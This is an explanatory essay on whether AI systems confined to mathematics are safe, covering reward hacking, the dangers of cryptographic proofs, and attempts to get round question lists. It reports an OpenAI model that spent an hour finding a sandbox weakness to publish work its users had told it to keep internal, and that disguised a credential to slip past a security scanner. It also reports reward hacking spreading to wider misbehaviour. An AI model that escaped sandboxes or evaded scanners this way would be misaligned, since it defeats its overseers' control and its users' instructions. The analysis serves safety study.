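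transfer = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere) / (relative gain in mathematics)

On tests that need little reasoning, a 10% relative improvement in mathematics went with an improvement of about 2.9% under reinforcement learning and a decline of about 4.1% under imitation. A survey of more than 20 other models found the same pattern across different sizes and designs.

This is probably because reinforcement learning changed the model less. When asked to write a resignation email, the version trained by imitation differed from the original model's preferred words in 158 places, while the version trained by reinforcement learning differed in 14. The imitation-trained version kept inserting words like "Wait" and "check", as if it were solving a hard math problem.

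In this experiment, skills learned from a plain right-or-wrong signal carried over more widely than skills learned by imitation. This complicates the case for training a prover with a checker to keep it ignorant of people.

The rise in the planning score is the result most relevant to agency. The planning questions were about which actions are possible and what they lead to, and training on mathematics multiplied the score by about six with either method. Some of this gain probably came from answering in the right format, because the original model scored only 10.7%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The science and programming scores started higher and rose less, and they are a better guide to how much reasoning carried over.

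This gives Yudkowsky's side of the argument some support, but less than it seems to. Qwen had already learned about programming, science and conversation from ordinary text, so training on mathematics may have taught it to reason more carefully about things it already knew. A model that had only ever seen mathematics could not apply that care to other subjects until somebody gave it material about them. Researchers could settle the matter by training a model on mathematics alone, then giving it a fixed amount of text about people or machines and measuring whether it learns faster than an untrained model.

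Nor do the tests measure what a model wants. A system could become a better planner without acquiring anything it wanted to plan for.

### Whether cheating on one task changes other behaviour

Training on tasks that a program can check might still change a model's aims if the model learns to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing what the developers wanted. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which learned to do this on programming tasks also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. Because the training tasks were not mathematical, the result is indirect evidence of a similar risk in mathematics.

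The warning applies more strongly when the checker is easier to cheat. If a model is rewarded for writing a list-sorting program that passes three tests, it can store the three expected answers and never sort anything. That trick would fail in Lean, because the statement to be proved would cover every possible list. A prover that trains against Lean therefore has fewer chances to learn to cheat, though bugs in the kernel and badly written statements still leave some. A model that writes proofs in ordinary language for another model to grade has many more chances, because a wrong argument can look convincing.

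A mathematics-only model might also generalise differently from one trained on human text. People often describe cheating together with lying and sabotage, so a general-purpose model could learn to treat them as parts of the same character. A model trained only on formal proofs has no such character to imitate. This is only a guess, and even if it is right, the model's cheating could still do damage by producing false proofs.

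OpenAI's general-purpose model that found the new arrangements for Erdős's unit-distance problem was designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company paused internal use of the model because it kept getting around restrictions.

In one case the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, for a public benchmark. Its users had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it offline, found one, and published its work. Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same barrier.

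In the other case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted private solutions, which it tried to obtain. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised the login credential it was using so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its private reasoning.

The first task was in machine learning, and OpenAI describes the second only as "a problem", so neither is a known case of a model breaking rules to do mathematics. But the same model had produced an important theorem, and OpenAI attributes the incidents to its persistence, which also makes such a model useful for hard problems. Persistence does no harm in a proof, where the obstacles are false lemmas and dead ends, but on a computer with files, credentials and a network, it can lead a model to bypass obstacles that are there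 for safety.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at recalling instructions during long tasks. Training the model to recall them better kept it within its limits for longer, so some of the violations may have come from losing track of instructions rather than deliberately breaking them. The company added a monitor that checks the whole course of a task and can stop it. It then restored limited access and saw no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

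A prover like AlphaProof could be just as persistent and still do none of this, because it can only take steps in a proof. The incident is therefore a reason to restrict what a persistent system can do and to avoid trusting a general-purpose model merely because its task is mathematical.

### The first two premises

None of the experiments tests a mathematics-only system at the level of current research, so they can provide evidence about the first two premises but can't settle them.

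| Evidence | Mathematics needs no world model | Mathematics needs no agency directed at the world |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that start from axioms | Supports it, for elementary mathematics | Supports it, since the agents choose their own problems but act only within proofs |
| AlphaGeometry's synthetic training | Supports it strongly for Olympiad geometry, with rules written by people | Supports it for proofs of that length |
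| Filtering of training data | Doesn't test it, but shows that builders can keep a chosen subject out | Doesn't test it, but suggests that tendencies are harder to remove than facts |
| Transfer from mathematical training | Doesn't test it, because the model already knew about the world | Weakens it slightly, because planning scores rose |
| Reward hacking on programming tasks | Doesn't test it | Weakens it where a model can cheat the checker |
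| OpenAI's long-running model | Doesn't test it | Weakens it for general-purpose models that can act outside the proof |

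## What mathematical results can do to the world

People could do harm with a system's theorems even if the system knows nothing about the world and wants nothing from it. The third premise, that mathematical results have little effect on the world, is about this kind of harm. A method for reading other people's bank transfers would be just as useful to a thief whatever the aims of the system that found it.

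### What a proof gives away

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from their product is hard. The owner of a key publishes the product and keeps the primes secret. In a toy key with the primes 53 and 61, the product is 3233. Anyone can encrypt a message, written as a number below 3233, by raising it to the 17th power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 3233. The owner decrypts it by raising the result to the power 2753 and again keeping the remainder. This works because 17 × 2753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 52 × 60. Someone who knows 53 and 61 can easily find 2753. Fast factoring would therefore let anyone work out private keys from public ones, as TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains.

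Suppose someone asks a prover to show that 3233 is a product of two numbers greater than 1:

```lean
theorem has_factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 3233 :=
  ⟨53, 61, by decide⟩
```

The proof consists of the two secret primes and a command that checks the arithmetic. Whoever reads it has broken the key.

The same theorem has another proof that doesn't reveal the primes. Fermat proved that if p is a prime other than 2, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2³²³² leaves a remainder of 1581 when divided by 3233, so 3233 isn't prime and must be a product of two smaller numbers. A computer can do the same calculation very quickly for a real key with a 617-digit product, and neither factor appears in the calculation. How much a proof reveals therefore depends on the statement and on whether the proof is constructive, meaning that it produces the object whose existence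 it proves.

A provability oracle that hides the proof and returns only one bit protects people from the prover, but not from its operators, who choose the questions. They could ask whether 3233 has a divisor between 2 and 28, then keep halving the range. The smaller factor of 3233 can't exceed 56, so six questions are enough to find it. The 617-digit key would take about a thousand. A prover that stayed silent on purpose could spoil the search, but it couldn't get the operators to accept a wrong factor, because they can check it by division.

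### Designs as theorems

Engineering problems can take the same form. Suppose a company wants a cylindrical can that holds at least 330 millilitres and uses at most 266 square centimetres of metal. With the radius r and height h in centimetres, the theorem to prove is

∃ r, h > 0 such that πr²h ≥ 330 and 2πr² + 2πrh ≤ 266

A constructive proof could give r = 3.75 and h = 7.5, which makes a can that holds about 331 millilitres and needs about 265 square centimetres of metal. The prover needs no information about cans beyond what is in the question, so all the knowledge about the world comes from the question, including any mistakes. The question left out the requirement that people be able to hold the can in one hand, so the proof describes a can that is as wide as it is tall.

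A wing, a computer chip or a molecule could replace the can if somebody can write down exactly what counts as success. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis but not with one designing nanomachinery, yet a prover could in principle receive the second task as a statement about the equations of quantum mechanics. Restricting its training data would not prevent this, since the question would supply the missing information. The obstacles are that someone has to state the physics and the desired behaviour precisely, and that the proof might be far too hard to find.

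Existence theorems are often the ones with practical uses. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Researchers needed another fourteen months to prove that no shorter trip existed, and the full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. A delivery company would have gained nothing from this remarkable proof, because its vans would have driven the same route without it.

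Physics raises a more speculative danger. People might ask a prover about unsolved problems, such as how to reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, and learn something that made it easy to build a weapon that turns matter directly into energy. However, a prover can only work out what follows from a theory, and it takes experiments to show whether the theory describes our universe. Physicists had to measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases before they could calculate whether a chain reaction was possible. The danger is greater if theories that physicists have already tested have consequences nobody has worked out, because a prover could find those without new measurements.

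### Savings from better algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on Gemini, already solves design problems of this kind. A person gives it a working program and an evaluator, code that scores any proposed replacement. Gemini models suggest changes, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The evaluator checks programs much as Lean's kernel checks a prover's proofs, although a good score is usually weaker evidence than a proof.

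The effects are much easier to measure than those of a theorem about prime numbers. The figures below are Google DeepMind's own, from *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The company also offers AlphaEvolve to business customers.

| Where AlphaEvolve was used | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
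| A matrix multiplication routine in Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| One of the largest AI models at Klarna, a payments company | Training speed doubled |
| Planning the flow of power in electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
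| Routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year |

For someone worried about AI, the results in the second and third rows matter most because they make AI cheaper to train. The saving on Gemini is small, and Google would need about 69 successive savings of that size to halve the training time. Klarna's result suggests there is more to gain where engineers have spent less effort on the code.

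A more fundamental improvement could come from mathematics. Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. A large matrix can be split into blocks, and those blocks split again, so the saving repeats at every level. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14.

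The work needed to multiply two very large n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and researchers measure progress by how far they can lower that exponent. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the best proven bound by having AlphaEvolve rewrite an optimisation program, then checked the result in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors. On 24 November, according to Root.cz, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. If so, doubling n would multiply the work by about 4.8. Root.cz notes that any practical benefit depends on how efficiently such methods run on real hardware. The exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at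 every size people use.

If someone found a practical version, every AI company could train larger models for the same money. The statement that such a method exists is purely mathematical, and a prover confined in all four ways could have proved it.

### Encryption

The third premise is weakest in cryptography. A cipher is a mathematical object, so working out how to break one requires almost no knowledge of the physical world. Most ciphers also rest on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and a new algorithm can disprove it.

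In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The model also improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, but HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely won't, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog. The post also says that Anthropic did not need a large team of specialists, and that its staff seem to have told the model to find results and kept it working until it did. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack on HAWK with Ludo Pulles, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that they had been one modest step short of the result.

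A more general result followed on 26 October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, a standard form of the SAT problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The disproof made no practical difference to solving 3-SAT. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than checking every possibility only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

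On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattice problems being hard. Claude had found a quantum algorithm that would solve scaled-up versions of some of these problems much faster than expected. Twenty-one independent cryptographers reviewed it in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that using it against the current standards would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few. The reviewers used AI models to help with this estimate, and they expect somebody to improve the attack soon.

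None of these results breaks encryption that people rely on today. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had repeatedly heard rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic had a fast method for factoring, which would threaten RSA. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Neither company has published such a method.

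Some mathematicians still think public-key cryptography is likely to be broken. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, estimated that breaking it is mathematically no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard found it suspicious that so few of the companies' many results concerned encryption, and thought they were probably hiding the work or selling it to governments. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* relays both comments from The Times. Buzzard was partly right about the hiding, because Anthropic had been showing its lattice results to reviewers since 16 November. But security researchers ordinarily hold back a result while experts check it, and no public evidence supports his suspicion about sales.

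The same mathematics can also strengthen encryption. Other findings in the lattice papers gave the reviewers more confidence in a slower type of lattice system with less internal structure. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing replacements for its old ones. It is better to rule out HAWK before banks adopt it than to replace it afterwards.

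That argument depends on having time to react. American government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to convert the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A practical factoring method published tomorrow would reach attackers years before those systems were ready. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA in early December in urging a faster change.

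### Attack and defence in software

Programs are also defined exactly, so provers can work on them directly. A proof that a program never writes outside the memory set aside for it, whatever input it receives, protects the program against a whole class of attacks. But if some input does make the program write outside that memory, finding that input helps an attacker as much as an engineer who wants to fix the fault.

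Whether strong provers favour attackers or defenders therefore depends on what people do with their answers. The long run seems to favour defenders, because a proof covers every input and stays valid until someone changes the program, while attackers can run out of faults to exploit. But a defender has to define "safe", prove that every important part meets the definition and replace the old software everywhere, whereas an attacker needs only one fault in one machine that nobody has updated. The plan azsantosk posted in 2022, to fund an intelligence agency with a prover's earnings, relied on this advantage for attackers.

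In October 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, found two critical faults in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the web. The firm Wiz found them separately. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that PHP's developers released emergency repairs on 21 October, but attempts to exploit the faults surged and some organisations took their sites offline. Defenders had found the faults first, but that did not give them enough time to prevent this disruption. The case is only indirect evidence about provers, because finding a fault differs from proving that none remain.

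Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for defence in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want AI to discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code, and attach a formal proof that the code meets a specification. Computers, laboratory machines, drones and weapons would run only code that has such a proof. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI, and AI would never write the proof checker. The appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI, since even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the plan is complex and that some components don't exist yet.

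Tegmark and Omohundro's strongest claim is that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because real computers have finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way.

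Even when a proof exists, putting it to use can be very hard. A machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and for some properties there may be no proof much shorter than a check of every state. Builders can avoid this by designing programs that are easy to prove things about, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend. But they expect that neural networks will mostly be too messy to verify, so other AI systems would have to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which nobody has done for a large model.

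A proof also covers only a mathematical description of a machine. The real machine may leak signals that the description leaves out, as Bob said of Alice's sealed chamber on the Moon. Tegmark and Omohundro list this problem among their open challenges, along with proving that a device would detect every physically possible form of tampering.

Specifications are also hard to get right. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the theorem would still be true when the thief got in. They also write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving something false, which holds only if the proof checker is sound. Verified checkers like those used for the Riemann proof make soundness much easier to ensure.

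These objections count much more against a guarantee for the whole world than against proofs that particular programs are safe. A verified program for decoding files or checking signatures would be worth having even if criminals could still trick its users. Free Press Journal's account of PHP shows how much harm a fault in one shared component can do, so a few hundred well-chosen proofs might prevent a lot of damage.

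### A list of permitted questions

The third premise fits some parts of mathematics well. A proof that something doesn't exist, like the one for the Swedish route, usually gives people nothing to build. Theorems that classify abstract objects or explain why a known fact is true are also mostly harmless for now, though uses can appear much later. Prime numbers had little practical use for centuries before RSA. The premise fits badly wherever a proof can contain a fast algorithm, the key to a cipher, a fault in a program, or a design.

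Operators might therefore allow only harmless questions. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, imposed a similar restriction, telling staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. According to Free Press Journal, he warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and the work continues on a need-to-know basis. OpenAI has not confirmed the message.

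A list of forbidden topics is easy to get around because mathematicians can translate problems from one topic into another. Deciding whether a round trip through every town on a map can be shorter than some limit is NP-complete, which means that any yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers are easy to check can be rewritten as a question of this kind. Somebody could therefore turn "Does 3233 have a divisor between 2 and 28?" into a map of imaginary towns and submit it under route planning. The translation doesn't make factoring any easier, but a prover strong enough to solve the route problem would also answer the forbidden question, even though nobody had openly asked it.

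Honest questions can also have consequences that nobody intended. The Exponential Time Hypothesis belongs to the theory of computation, and a cautious committee could well have put it on the permitted list. The Cryptography Incident Review Group notes that within five weeks of OpenAI announcing its disproof, researchers had used it to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need no quantum computer and are separate from Anthropic's. To keep such results off the list, the committee would have had to foresee a use that depended on the proof it was deciding whether to request.

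A list of individual statements would work better than a list of topics. Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, so nobody can have hidden a modern encryption key in it. If the operators allowed only famous old conjectures and released only one bit about each, very little could leak. But they would also give up most of the smaller lemmas that working mathematicians want, as well as verified software, since every new program needs a new theorem. The list would bind only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI has released models that anyone can download and run, and Chen's instruction doesn't apply to the people who run them.
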